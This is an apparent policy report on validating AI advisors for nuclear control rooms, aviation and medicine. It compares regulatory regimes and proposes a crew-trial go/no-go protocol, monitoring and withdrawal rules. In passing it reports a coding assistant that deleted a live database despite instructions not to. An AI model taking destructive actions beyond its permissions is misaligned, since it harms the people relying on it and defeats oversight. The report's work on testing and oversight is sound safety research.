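Morrow and Hughes Green (2026) explain in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* that NRC staff can adjust the depth of a Part 53 review to a design's novelty, safety significance and dependence on people. An AI advisor may therefore get a lighter review in a plant that can reach a safe state without its operators than in one that needs them to do so.

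### Integrated system validation step by step

A company that adds an AI advisor to an existing plant first has to decide whether the change needs this kind of validation. The NRC expects it for any modification that may change the crew's tasks, make them more demanding or interfere with existing displays and procedures. Minor changes are exempt, but software that tells a crew which pipe is leaking would probably not qualify.

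The applicant then chooses the operating conditions to test, including start-up, shutdown, accidents, sudden changes in workload and, as far as possible, fatigue. Some scenarios must also include failures of sensors, automation, alarms, displays and on-screen procedures. The NRC warns against relying on "textbook" accidents or on scenarios in which designers expect only good results. Before any crew takes part, the applicant checks on paper that the displays provide what each task needs and follow design guidelines, and fixes any significant problems.

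The people who run the validation may work for the same company as the designers, but they must never have contributed to the design. Their simulator should match the real control room in its layout, alarms, noise, lighting and the delay before data reach the screen. Matching the delay matters for an AI advisor whose diagnosis depends on fresh readings.

The participants should be licensed operators, not instructors or engineers. The applicant shouldn't pick crews known to be good, or people who took part in earlier evaluations. The tests have to cover the smallest, normal and largest shifts. Crews train until their performance stops improving, but not on the test scenarios. A separate group tries out the whole procedure beforehand. Because there are so few crews, the NRC prefers balancing the scenarios among them to assigning scenarios at random.

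For every measure, the applicant states in advance what counts as acceptable and whether the measure decides the result or only helps to explain it. The threshold can come from an engineering requirement, an existing system, the record of several earlier systems or expert judgement. The guide sets no minimum number of crews and no maximum failure rate, so two applicants could both follow it with trials of very different strength.

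Someone other than the original analyst has to check the analysis, and the applicant has to allow for performance varying more in the plant than in the test. An older NRC report on the method, NUREG/CR-6393, requires a "logical and defensible inference" from the validation tests to performance in operation.

NRC staff judge the result. They review the detailed scenarios and criteria, and may watch the trials. If crews miss a pass/fail criterion, the applicant has to resolve the problem before the design is accepted. The applicant should normally check the solution with the method that revealed the problem, which usually means another crew test.

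This makes integrated system validation a gate in practice, although the guide isn't law. But under a separate rule, 10 CFR 50.59, the owner of an operating plant can make many changes without the NRC's prior approval. The owner applies the rule's criteria first, so the NRC might not review an advisor before crews start using it.

The guide doesn't mention wrong advice. A failed sensor could lead an advisor to a wrong diagnosis, but an applicant could also meet the requirement for failed automation by switching the advisor off, which a crew would notice much more easily. The NRC does ask for situations designed to cause human errors, to test whether crews can recover. A reviewer could reasonably request wrong-advice scenarios on that basis, but applicants don't have to volunteer them.

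### The Finnish trial at Olkiluoto 3

*Human Factors Assessment of a new control room system* (Leitner and Miller, 2022) describes a full validation at Olkiluoto 3, a Finnish reactor with a digital control room. To keep the trial independent, the supplier hired the authors' two outside firms. Preparation began in 2015, and crews took part in 2019.

Six licensed crews each ran two of four scenarios, with three crews per scenario. The runs were planned to last three to six hours and included smoke in the control room, a failure of the electronic operating manual and phone calls from managers. Three human factors experts and three simulator instructors watched. A crew's behaviour was not supposed to make the event escalate unexpectedly, damage major equipment or cause a relevant delay, and no serious error was supposed to go both undetected and uncorrected.

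Situation awareness was the hardest thing to measure. When the researchers stopped the simulator and asked operators about their next task, one might name a single valve and another a 5% increase in power. Both answers were correct, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the operators understood their work in the same way. The trial also counted a crew as aware if at least one member knew the state of the plant and could act on it. That would be too lenient for a trial of an AI advisor, because a turbine operator may know that the advisor's diagnosis is wrong while the supervisor follows it.

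The Finnish regulator, STUK, used the results in deciding whether the plant was ready, before it allowed the first fuel to be loaded. But the trial was too small to establish a low failure rate. Even if all 12 runs had been free of serious failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would have been about 22%, treating the runs as independent. For a single scenario with three runs, it would have been 63%.

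### Validation in stages

The engineering association IEEE publishes a voluntary guide, IEEE 2411 (IEEE, 2022), for validating nuclear systems with users before they enter service. It covers single components and subsystems as well as whole control rooms, so a developer could use it to plan a separate test of an AI advisor. Failing such a test has no legal effect unless a regulator or customer has required the developer to follow the guide.

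The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Multi-Stage Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2019) proposes several tests during development instead of one at the end. Each test has its own objective, method and result, and together they support the final conclusion. A developer could test the advisor's explanations with a few operators, then the advisor on a part-task simulator, and finally the whole control room. Testing in stages lets the developer try more scenarios and find problems while they are still cheap to fix.

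The experts who reviewed the proposal doubted that researchers could pool raw data from different stages, since the design changes between them. The final version combines the conclusions of each stage instead. By the same reasoning, a developer shouldn't report clean runs with an early prototype and clean runs with the finished advisor as one sample.

The experts also disagreed about whether validation should continue after the plant starts operating. Some feared that nobody would then know when a system had been "validated". The agency still kept operation as a stage of validation. Both views make sense for an AI advisor, which needs a clear decision before first use and further checks as the model and the crews' habits change.

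### Nuclear regulators and AI

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's regulatory laboratory, RegLab, brings regulators, plant operators and developers together to discuss new technology. Its first cycle examined AI for detecting anomalies in live plant data. According to the agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, participants concluded that explainability alone is not enough where the safety implications are high. They also wanted several independent layers of protection, good data and auditable justifications.

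This conclusion fits the simulator evidence, but it didn't come from a test with crews. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that participants wrote a mock safety case and discussed it in depth over two workshops. About 30 people attended the one in Toronto in October 2025 (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *AI in nuclear operations*). The published accounts mention no simulator runs. The project recommends standards for verifying and validating AI, and a future cycle could help write them by testing the anomaly detector with a real crew.

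The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has run similar exercises, called regulatory sandboxes. *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* (World Nuclear News) quotes the ONR as saying that there is little established good practice to regulate AI against.

In the US, an NRC working group considered nine options for updating its guidance. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) lists new rulemaking and making no change among the least preferred. An earlier analysis had found potential gaps in 71 regulatory guides, including testing programmes that may omit AI. The NRC's web page on AI, *Super Intelligence* (the US government's new term for AI), was updated in November 2026. It lists a steering committee, a workshop and a strategic plan, but no requirement to test AI with crews.

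Existing requirements may be enough if regulators apply them properly. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026), who works at Halden, argues that a system's intended use should determine how it is validated, whatever technology it contains. Bye sees few regulatory concerns when engineers use a language model to search operating experience away from the control room, but would treat the same tool like any other control room advisory system if it gave operators live advice. On this view, the troubleshooting assistant planned for US plants would need a crew test as soon as operators could consult it during a fault, even if its software stayed the same.

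Refineries and chemical plants have no equivalent of integrated system validation. The US process safety rule requires companies to consider human factors when they analyse hazards and to review changes before making them, but it doesn't require simulator trials with operators. A company could install an AI advisor after a paper review, and the main pressure for a stronger test would have to come from its own engineers or its insurer.

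### Approving advice for controllers and pilots

European air traffic research projects pass through stages of maturity, from an idea to a system ready for industry to build. Real-time simulations with controllers usually provide evidence in the middle and later stages, and reviewers decide whether a project is ready to advance. Their approval lets the research continue but doesn't permit anyone to use the advisor on live traffic.

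Before putting a new tool into service, a European air traffic provider must assess the safety of the change. The national authority can choose to review that assessment, and if it does, the provider needs its approval before making the change. The law lets the provider decide what evidence to gather, which can include a simulation. Poor simulation results could stop the change, but nothing in this process guarantees that anyone will test how controllers respond to unsafe advice from the tool.

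The rule for large aircraft is more specific. Paragraph 25.1302 of both the European and US certification requirements requires that trained pilots be able to use the installed equipment to do their tasks safely. As far as practicable, the equipment must also let them manage errors that can reasonably be expected in service. The manufacturer can show this by analysis or by evaluations in a simulator or in flight. The authority decides whether the evidence is good enough, and failure blocks certification. Following a plausible but wrong recommendation is such an error, so the rule gives authorities a basis for demanding a test of it. An assistant on a pilot's tablet may avoid this process, because portable devices generally come under airline operating rules instead.

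The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, covering AI that assists people and AI that works with them as a team. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) calls them the agency's first regulatory proposal on the subject and lists human factors among their topics. Unmanned Airspace reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add this general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. Until that happens, developers can use EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which includes human factors objectives but isn't binding.

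### A simulator study that counted against approval

Airbus and Dassault asked EASA between 2019 and 2022 to approve aircraft that one pilot could fly during cruise while the other rests, according to The Independent's *Plans for planes to be flown with one pilot in cockpit*. EASA required this to be at least as safe as flying with two pilots. The case concerns crew size and conventional automation, but the same requirement would suit an AI advisor.

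*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes trials in an Airbus A350 full-flight simulator in Munich. In one scenario, a passenger became increasingly ill. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed. The resting pilot waited outside the simulator and returned about two minutes after the other pilot called for help. To allow for drowsiness after waking, the returning pilot couldn't act or join in decisions for 15 minutes.

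*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) states that most participants had difficulty keeping to that rule. Several pilots thought a fixed waiting time was unrealistic in an emergency. In separate trials in an A320 simulator, crews said it was hard to work as a team again after one member had been away. Those trials found no effect of drowsiness on performance, but they had few participants, and earlier research suggests that drowsiness can last up to 35 minutes.

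EASA concluded that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the agency wants more research and new technology before it recommends single-pilot flights on large airliners.

The simulator trials were too small to measure how much risk the change would add, as their designers acknowledge. Neither A350 scenario had two pilots in the cockpit throughout, so the results couldn't be compared directly with normal flying. The manufacturers also hadn't given the researchers details of the systems meant to help pilots hand over to each other. This evidence would have been inadequate if EASA had needed proof of danger to refuse approval. It counted against approval because approval required showing equal safety. A simulator gate for an AI advisor works only if it has the same requirement.

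### Medical devices and the software that escapes review

Manufacturers who follow IEC 62366-1, an international standard for medical devices, identify how people could cause harm while using a device, then test the final design with its intended users. The standard is voluntary, but regulators widely accept compliance with it as evidence of safe use.

In guidance from 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that at least 15 people from each distinct group of users perform the critical tasks, those where a mistake could cause serious harm, under realistic conditions. The FDA sets no pass mark, but the manufacturer has to investigate every serious mistake and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. FDA reviewers judge the evidence and can refuse to clear the device.

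A test with 15 people has a 79% chance of exposing a screen that misleads 10% of users, but even if none of the 15 made a mistake, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 18%. The guidance also concentrates on errors in using the device, such as misreading a dose. A doctor who correctly reads a dangerous recommendation and then follows it has made no such error. A manufacturer could therefore overlook the problem unless it treats judging the advice as a critical task.

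Some decision-support software is exempt from this requirement. Under a 2016 US law, software for health professionals isn't a medical device if it meets four conditions: it doesn't analyse medical images or certain signals, it works with medical information, it supports a professional's decision, and the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation rather than rely mainly on the software. In 2022, the FDA took the view that software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the last condition, because users wouldn't have time for that review. A sepsis dosing advisor would therefore probably count as a device. In a January 2026 revision, the FDA relaxed its approach to some software that gives a single recommendation.

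The exemption assumes that people who can check the advice will do so. The clinicians in the antibiotics study rarely opened the explanations, so this assumption should be tested separately. European law is stricter and normally requires an independent body to assess software that informs treatment decisions.

The DECIDE-AI guideline (Vasey and colleagues, 2022) sets out what researchers should report about small, early trials of AI advisors with real patients. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. They cover the users' training, how often users agreed with the advice, why they departed from it, and what errors occurred. Following the guideline would make trials easier to compare, but it sets no pass mark, so a trial can comply fully and still show that an advisor is unsafe.

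### AMLAS and the safety case for a sepsis advisor

AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine learning, helps developers build a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its six stages cover the model's role, safety requirements, data, training, testing and deployment. At each stage, the developer records evidence and explains how it supports the argument. York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy also contributed to a later UK nuclear sandbox, according to ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing*.

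Researchers from Imperial College London and York applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician. They used stored records to compare how often the model and doctors made hazardous treatment decisions. The model made fewer in three of four scenarios, and there was no significant difference in the fourth. They then retrained the model with penalties for unsafe decisions, which made it safer without reducing its estimated performance.

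All of this concerns the model. The later mannequin experiment, in which doctors stopped most but not all of the unsafe doses, provides the missing evidence about the people using it. In a safety case, tests on stored data support the claim that the advisor rarely recommends a dangerous dose, and the simulation supports the claim that a doctor will usually stop one. The second claim holds only if the invented doses in the simulation resemble the model's real errors.

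### Human oversight under the European AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. Users must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the Act's term for over-reliance), interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Other articles require developers to test these systems against criteria set beforehand, and the organisations that use them to assign oversight to competent people.

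The Act doesn't require a trial with crews. A developer could add an override button and a warning about automation bias without finding out whether anyone uses the button when the advice is wrong. Bye similarly questions whether human oversight is possible without human insight.

The Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply to advisors that are part of medical devices needing independent assessment, and probably to some used as safety components in electricity supply. Aviation is mostly handled separately. Under Article 108, lawmakers must build the requirements into aviation rules, which is the purpose of EASA's proposal. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as critical infrastructure and from August 2027 for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves these dates to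 December 2027 and August 2028.

### Wrong advice and model updates

A model update can change an advisor's mistakes without changing the interface. Suppose the old version sometimes named the wrong pipe but showed low confidence when it did, while the new version makes half as many mistakes but shows high confidence in all of them. Offline accuracy has improved, but the crew may now accept far more of the wrong advice. Under the NRC's guide, a plant could argue that it needs no new validation because the crew's tasks are the same.

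Retesting after every update would also be difficult. The NRC discourages using people who took part in earlier evaluations, so a plant with six crews that used three in each test would run out of new crews after two tests. In medicine, the FDA can approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes, which lets the manufacturer make them without a new application. Such a plan could specify which changes require another test with users.

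| Regime | Status in late 2026 | Must users face wrong advice? | Must users test a model update? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NRC integrated system validation | US guidance | Not explicitly, but automation and displays must fail | If it may change tasks or their demands |
| IEEE 2411 | Voluntary guide | Not compulsory | Not compulsory |
| US process safety rule | Law | No | No, but the company must review changes |
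| Flight-deck approval (25.1302) | Law | Not explicitly, but pilots must be able to manage expected errors | Only if needed to show that the changed design complies |
| European air traffic rules | Law | No | No, but the provider must assess the safety of the change |
| EASA's AI specifications | Proposal | Not yet binding | Not yet binding |
| FDA human factors guidance and IEC 62366-1 | US guidance and voluntary standard | Not explicitly, but users must perform critical tasks | If it affects how safely people can use the device |
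| DECIDE-AI | Reporting guideline | No | No |
| AMLAS | Voluntary method | No | No, but the safety case needs updating |
| EU AI Act | Law, with later dates for high-risk duties | No, but the design must help users avoid over-reliance | No, but a substantial modification needs a new conformity assessment |

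## A go/no-go protocol for an advisory agent

None of the existing regimes clearly requires a developer to show how a crew copes with wrong advice from an AI, so a plant that wants such a gate has to design its own. The seven steps below are a proposal for an advisory agent in a nuclear control room. They combine rules from nuclear validation, clinical trials and software testing, and nobody seems to have tried them all together. The agent reads the plant's sensors, searches procedures, suggests a cause and a response, and answers questions, but it can't operate equipment.

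1. Define the permitted use and the comparison. The requirements depend on the use, as Bye argues, so the developer first lists the faults the agent may advise on, who may consult it and which data it can read. The comparison is the crew as it works today, with its usual alarms and procedures.
2. Freeze the version, including the model, its standing instructions (the prompt), the documents it searches, its tools and the screen. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, did much of this in a 2025 field trial of AI Consult, an advisor that checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a network of Kenyan clinics. They used one dated release of GPT-4o and kept the alert prompt under version control.
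3. Pass offline tests and a silent trial. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) recommends that a silent trial also check for delays, missing data and cases the model doesn't support. Engineers should compare each diagnosis with what the repair team found.
4. Register the scenarios, measures and thresholds with someone outside the company. The NRC's guide already expects thresholds in advance. For AI agents, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly recommends setting minimum results before the runs and keeping the measures separate instead of merging them into one score.
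5. Run the crews. Licensed crews who normally work together face similar faults with and without the agent, as the ethylene operators did with their tools. Most of the advice is right, as Foyle and Hooey recommend, and the rest ranges from mediocre to dangerous, as in Morey's tests of nurses. In some runs the advice is missing.
6. Have independent people judge the result. In the Kenyan trial, two physicians reviewed each possible treatment failure without knowing whether the clinician had used the AI, and a third settled disagreements. For a control room, operators from another company could first judge the outcome from a log without the agent's messages, then use the full log to judge the cause.
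7. Decide. The plant's owner applies the registered rule. As in EASA's review of single-pilot flights, missing evidence counts against approval. An owner who wants to overrule the result has to give the regulator written reasons.

Step 3 needs more care than developers usually take. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials, and nearly all reported technical measures of accuracy, but far fewer checked the output against what was actually wrong with the patient. Each plant also needs its own silent trial, because two reactors can differ in their sensors and maintenance. The reviewers similarly warn that a tool that works in one hospital may not work in another (Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*).

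Penda's experience suggests why step 6 matters. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's quality team audited 100 outputs from the first version of AI Consult in 2024 and found none unsafe. A panel of physicians later reviewed 1,469 records from July to September of that year and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them, or 7.8% (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*). At that rate, the chance of finding no harmful recommendations in the 99 outputs the quality team could rate would have been about 1 in 3,000. The cases came from different months, but the two groups probably also judged harm differently.

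### The decision rule

The owner first applies three tests to each task:

- When the advice is right, crews do better than unaided crews by at least a stated amount.
- When the advice is wrong or missing, crews do no worse than unaided crews by more than a margin fixed beforehand.
- No critical failure traced to the agent goes unrecovered.

| Result | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Go | Every task passes all three tests |
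| Restricted use | Only some tasks pass all three, and the software can block the others |
| No-go | Anything else, including inconclusive results on every task |

A critical failure is a breach of a safety limit or a harmful action, such as stopping a working cooling pump. The crew has recovered if it corrects the problem within the time the plant's safety analysis allows. The judges trace a failure to the agent if the log shows that the crew was following the agent's advice or waiting for it. If they can't agree, the failure counts against the agent.

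The third test is separate from the averages because an average can hide a rare disaster. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score for the same reason.

The second test is strict because the developer estimates the agent's error rate mostly from quiet days, and the rate may be much higher in an emergency. The test limits the damage if it is. Wrong advice nearly always wastes some time, however, so an agent that is rarely wrong could fail the test even if it would do more good than harm.

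### An invented agent with one clear pass

Suppose 12 crews test an agent on three tasks: leaks, failed sensors and pump failures. For each task, a crew gets one fault with right advice, one with wrong advice and one where the agent goes silent, plus a matching unaided run for each fault. The advised runs include enough routine questions to keep wrong advice to about a tenth of all advice. The team has registered a minimum gain of 20 seconds and a maximum delay of 30 seconds in reaching a safe state. All the runs with missing advice stay within the delay limit.

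| Task | Average gain with right advice (95% lower bound) | Average delay with wrong advice (95% upper bound) | Unrecovered critical failures | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaks | 50 s (27 s) | 5 s (26 s) | 0 | Pass |
| Failed sensors | 60 s (34 s) | 15 s (41 s) | 0 | Inconclusive |
| Pump failures | 55 s (32 s) | 10 s (28 s) | 1 | Fail |

The bounds come from the usual formula for 12 crews, for example 15 + 1.80 × 50/√12 = 41 seconds for failed sensors, where 50 seconds is the standard deviation across crews. An average delay of 15 seconds would be acceptable, but the data can't rule out 41. The result is therefore inconclusive, and the agent is not allowed to advise on failed sensors. If the average and the spread stayed the same, about 32 crews would be needed to bring the bound below 30 seconds.

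The developer can't keep adding crews until the agent passes, because an unsafe agent would pass too often. To test more crews, the developer has to register a second stage with a stricter threshold before the first crew starts, or run a new trial.

One crew followed the agent's advice to stop a healthy pump and noticed the mistake only after a temperature had exceeded its limit. This is enough to fail the task, even though the average for pump failures looks fine.

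The result is restricted use, for leaks only. This restriction is hard to enforce with a conversational agent, because a worried supervisor will ask it about a pump anyway. A notice telling operators not to ask is too weak, so the software has to recognise questions on excluded topics and refuse to answer them. The team has to test those refusals with reworded questions. If the agent can't refuse reliably, the result becomes no-go.

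Even the pass on leaks is modest evidence. Twelve wrong-advice runs without a critical failure put an upper bound of 22% on the failure rate. If the agent is wrong about at most 1.7% of leaks, wrong advice would cause a critical failure in at most about 0.4% of leaks. Bye contrasts AI systems that are right 94% of the time with nuclear process control, which requires failure rates of about one in a million. No trial with crews could demonstrate such a rate. The automatic trip and the other protection systems therefore have to work independently of the agent, so that the plant's safety case doesn't rest on its advice.

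### What agents add to the trial

An agent can give a different answer each time it meets the same fault. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each coding agent ten times on 500 software repair tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. They estimated that in five attempts it would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time. Setting the model to always choose the most likely next word didn't remove the variation. These were medium-sized and large open models working on code, and current models succeed far more often. But Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over two years of releases.

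They measure consistency by running each task several times and averaging this over the tasks:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at that task. An agent that names the right pipe in nine runs out of ten scores 0.64, and one that does so in five scores 0. An agent that always names the wrong pipe scores a perfect 1, so the developer has to report accuracy as well.

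Replays need no crew, so the developer can run 300 for each scenario. If none of them produces dangerous advice, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous advice in that scenario is 1%. In the crew runs, the agent may give correct advice when the experimenters expected it to be wrong. The judges should therefore classify the advice from the log before they learn how the crew performed.

A user's question can also mislead the agent. If a supervisor asks why line B is leaking when the leak is in line A, the agent may explain a leak that doesn't exist, and the crew could mistake its own guess for a second opinion. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which models built on invented clinical details in 50% to 82% of cases. On another benchmark, a plausible falsehood in the question lowered average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. The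 trial should include runs in which an actor playing the supervisor suggests the wrong cause, and offline tests should include the same question in a neutral form and with a false premise.

An agent should also ask for missing facts. Sivanathan and colleagues describe 1,000 simulated consultations about headaches. Models recognised that they didn't yet have enough information to decide in 5.2% of cases with a complete history, and in only 13.8% when four fifths of the information was missing. In a control room, the agent should at least report when a sensor is out of service.

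There is much less evidence on whether fluent text persuades trained crews. The trial could test this by giving some crews a wrong diagnosis as a single line, and giving others the same diagnosis in the agent's own words and letting them ask it questions. In the Turing test planned for a ventilator advisor, 350 clinicians would judge whether treatment plans came from a person or an AI. Passing would be a good sign when the plans are right, but a wrong plan may be harder to catch if it sounds like a colleague wrote it.

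Tools can fail too. The plant database may time out, return old readings or send the same data in a different format. Rabanser and colleagues inject such faults and compare the agent's accuracy before and after. They also mention a coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Instructions are therefore a poor safeguard, and the agent's account should be read-only. The team should still count blocked attempts to do anything else, because they show what the agent would have done with more access.

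The log has to contain enough to replay the run:

- the version of each component
- every reading the agent received, with its time
- every search or tool call, including failed ones
- everything the crew asked
- the exact text on the screen and when it appeared
- the crew's control actions and the displays they opened

In the Kenyan trial, a configuration error gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to the AI, affecting 45 consultations. A log of what each participant saw lets researchers find such mistakes. The team also needs a rule for handling runs with incomplete logs, or it may be tempted to discard those with embarrassing results.

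### Which changes require another test

Predetermined change control plans, which let manufacturers update medical devices without a new application, offer a model for this protocol. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that manufacturers describe planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely effects. A change that does not meet the plan's performance criteria has to go through the ordinary assessment, which can mean a new application (FDA, *Final Guidance*, 2025).

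A plant could write a similar plan with three levels of testing. A replay uses stored cases and all the trial scenarios, without crews. A partial repeat adds a short silent trial and wrong-advice runs with about six crews on the affected tasks. A full repeat goes through all seven steps again.

| Change | Test required |
| --- | --- |
| Faster server, with the same model and settings | Replay |
| Revised procedure in the document library | Replay, then a partial repeat if any recommendation changes |
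| New wording in the prompt | Replay, then a partial repeat if advice, confidence or refusals change |
| New read-only sensor feed or search tool | Partial repeat |
| New layout, alert sound or way of showing confidence | Partial repeat |
| New or retrained model, including a supplier's update | Full repeat |
| New task, new group of users or permission to act | Full repeat with a new statement of permitted use |

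The replay should compare the two versions case by case, not just their averages. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses paired tests of this kind to find tasks on which an agent has improved or got worse. Suppose an update fixes 12 of 200 stored cases and breaks four others. Accuracy rises by four percentage points, but one of the new errors could be dangerous, and no crew has faced it. Even one dangerous new error should trigger at least a partial repeat of the trial.

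Six crews have a 95% chance of exposing an error that misleads 40% of crews, but only a 26% chance if it misleads 5%. Six crews are therefore too few to test a new model, whose errors may all be different. Repeating the full trial for each new model will be slow and expensive, so a plant probably can't adopt every one. Its contract should keep the approved version available and forbid updates without notice. If the supplier retires that version before the next one has passed, the crew has to work without the agent.

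### The case for releasing in stages

The strongest objection to a gate is that people may be harmed while the tool is held back. Michigan Public (2026) quotes a Kenyan clinician, Njeri, who credits AI Consult with catching a child's condition that needed medication and perhaps surgery. Without it, Njeri said, "that child would have just gone home." A simulator trial that took a year to prepare would have delayed that second check by a year.

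A trial at Penda in early 2025 provides better evidence than one child's case. Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic and ran it silently for the rest. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits, and independent physicians rated a random sample of them without knowing which clinicians had the AI. Clinicians with the AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The researchers estimate that AI Consult would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda alone. At that rate, each month of delay would mean about 1,800 more visits with diagnostic errors. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

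However, fewer errors may not mean healthier patients. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off between measures that researchers can attribute more clearly to the AI and measures that matter more, such as deaths. The later trial by Agweyu and colleagues measured treatment failure within 14 days among 9,347 patients. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the AI, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The plausible range was from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the AI to one more, so delaying deployment could have done considerable harm or none.

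Under-reliance may explain part of the result. Experts rated 918 of 1,000 red alerts, the most serious kind, as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 195.

For rare reactor faults, delay does far less harm. Suppose each of the 94 US reactors has a particular type of leak once in ten years, and an agent raises crews' success rate in handling it from 90% to 96%. During a six-month delay across the whole fleet, crews would face about five of these leaks without the agent, and would fail 0.3 more times on average than they would with it.

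Small trials miss rare failures, but so do moderately large field trials. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients, or nearly two and a half years at the trial's rate of enrolment. They also had no non-inferiority margin for safety, and they warn against reading the lack of a difference as proof of equal safety. A simulator trial can at least include a dangerous recommendation by design, rather than wait for one to occur.

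Good evidence supports the complaint that simulators are artificial. Penda's staff discovered only after releasing AI Consult that many simultaneous requests had made it too slow. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so the advice came too late. A silent trial at full load could have revealed the slowness, but finding the late notes would have required observing ordinary work. These problems are a reason to add a period of limited use after the simulator trial, but they justify skipping the simulator only in some workplaces.

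Staged release also yields far more data. The review of 1,469 Kenyan records contained 115 harmful recommendations that were real rather than invented for a trial. Of these, 67 appeared in the clinicians' final notes, so b was about 58%. The tool would probably have failed the second test of the go/no-go rule, but it may still have done more good than harm, because it also led clinicians to remove all the risk from 118 other records. The counts don't show whether the harms and benefits were equally serious. Sivanathan and colleagues report that a follow-up review found no patients harmed as a result.

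A small simulation could have warned Penda, though, before any of the 67 recommendations entered a patient's notes. If 12 clinicians had each received one harmful recommendation and behaved the same way, the chance of at least three following it would have been more than 99%.

Staged release is better if cases are common, results appear within days, mistakes are usually reversible and the existing service has serious gaps. Most primary care advice fits this description, as does searching documents for next week's maintenance. The first stage should still be a randomised comparison, with the advisor running silently for the control group. A rule that weighs benefits against harms is also fairer in these settings than the strict second test, because researchers can estimate the error rate from thousands of real cases.

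Sepsis dosing is common too, but one extreme dose can kill, so simulator trials should come first and a staged release second. The same applies to air traffic conflicts. For rare emergencies in a control room or cockpit, a staged release yields almost no relevant data, so the simulator gate is clearly better.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

Approval should expire unless the plant keeps checking the agent. There are few good examples of this kind of monitoring to copy. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

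Penda tracked the share of visits that still had a red alert at the end. In the first month, this "left in red" rate was only slightly lower for clinicians who saw the alerts than for those whose alerts were hidden, although the alerts were generally good. Penda then coached the clinicians and told each one how they ranked, and the rate fell substantially.

The acceptance rate is an easy way to detect under-reliance, but a clinician can raise it by obeying wrong alerts. In the later trial, experts judged 42 of the 1,000 red alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. A plant should therefore have outside experts rate a random sample of recommendations every month, and then calculate the acceptance rate separately for right and wrong advice.

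The withdrawal rules also need numbers. Suppose the owner approved the agent on the assumption that at most 1.7% of its advice is wrong. If that is still true, the chance of finding 26 or more errors in the next 1,000 recommendations is at most about 2.5%, so 26 errors could be the threshold for withdrawal.

| Event | Response |
| --- | --- |
| An unrecovered critical failure traced to the agent | Switch it off at all plants using that version |
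| An unapproved model, prompt or tool | Switch it off until the approved version is back |
| More errors than the limit allows | Suspend the affected tasks, or the whole agent if the cause is unclear |
| Crews fail a repeat simulator test with wrong advice | Suspend the affected tasks |
| Incomplete logs for more than a day | Suspend use until logging works |

The repeat simulator tests should run after six months and then every year, because routine questions reveal little about how crews would handle advice in an emergency. Bye suggests, as a "wild idea", that a language model could mix good and bad advice at random to keep operators alert. That would be reckless in a running plant but could work well in simulator training.

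Someone other than the developer must have the authority to stop the agent. In the Kenyan trial, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending or ending the trial. The researchers had to report serious events to the board within 48 hours. A control room needs a faster way to stop the agent, so the shift supervisor should be able to turn it off immediately without asking anyone. An outside board would then decide whether it can be used again.

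Turning the agent off should usually mean returning it to silent mode, so that the engineers can keep recording its mistakes while the crew works without its advice. The crew will have practised working this way in the runs where the agent went silent.
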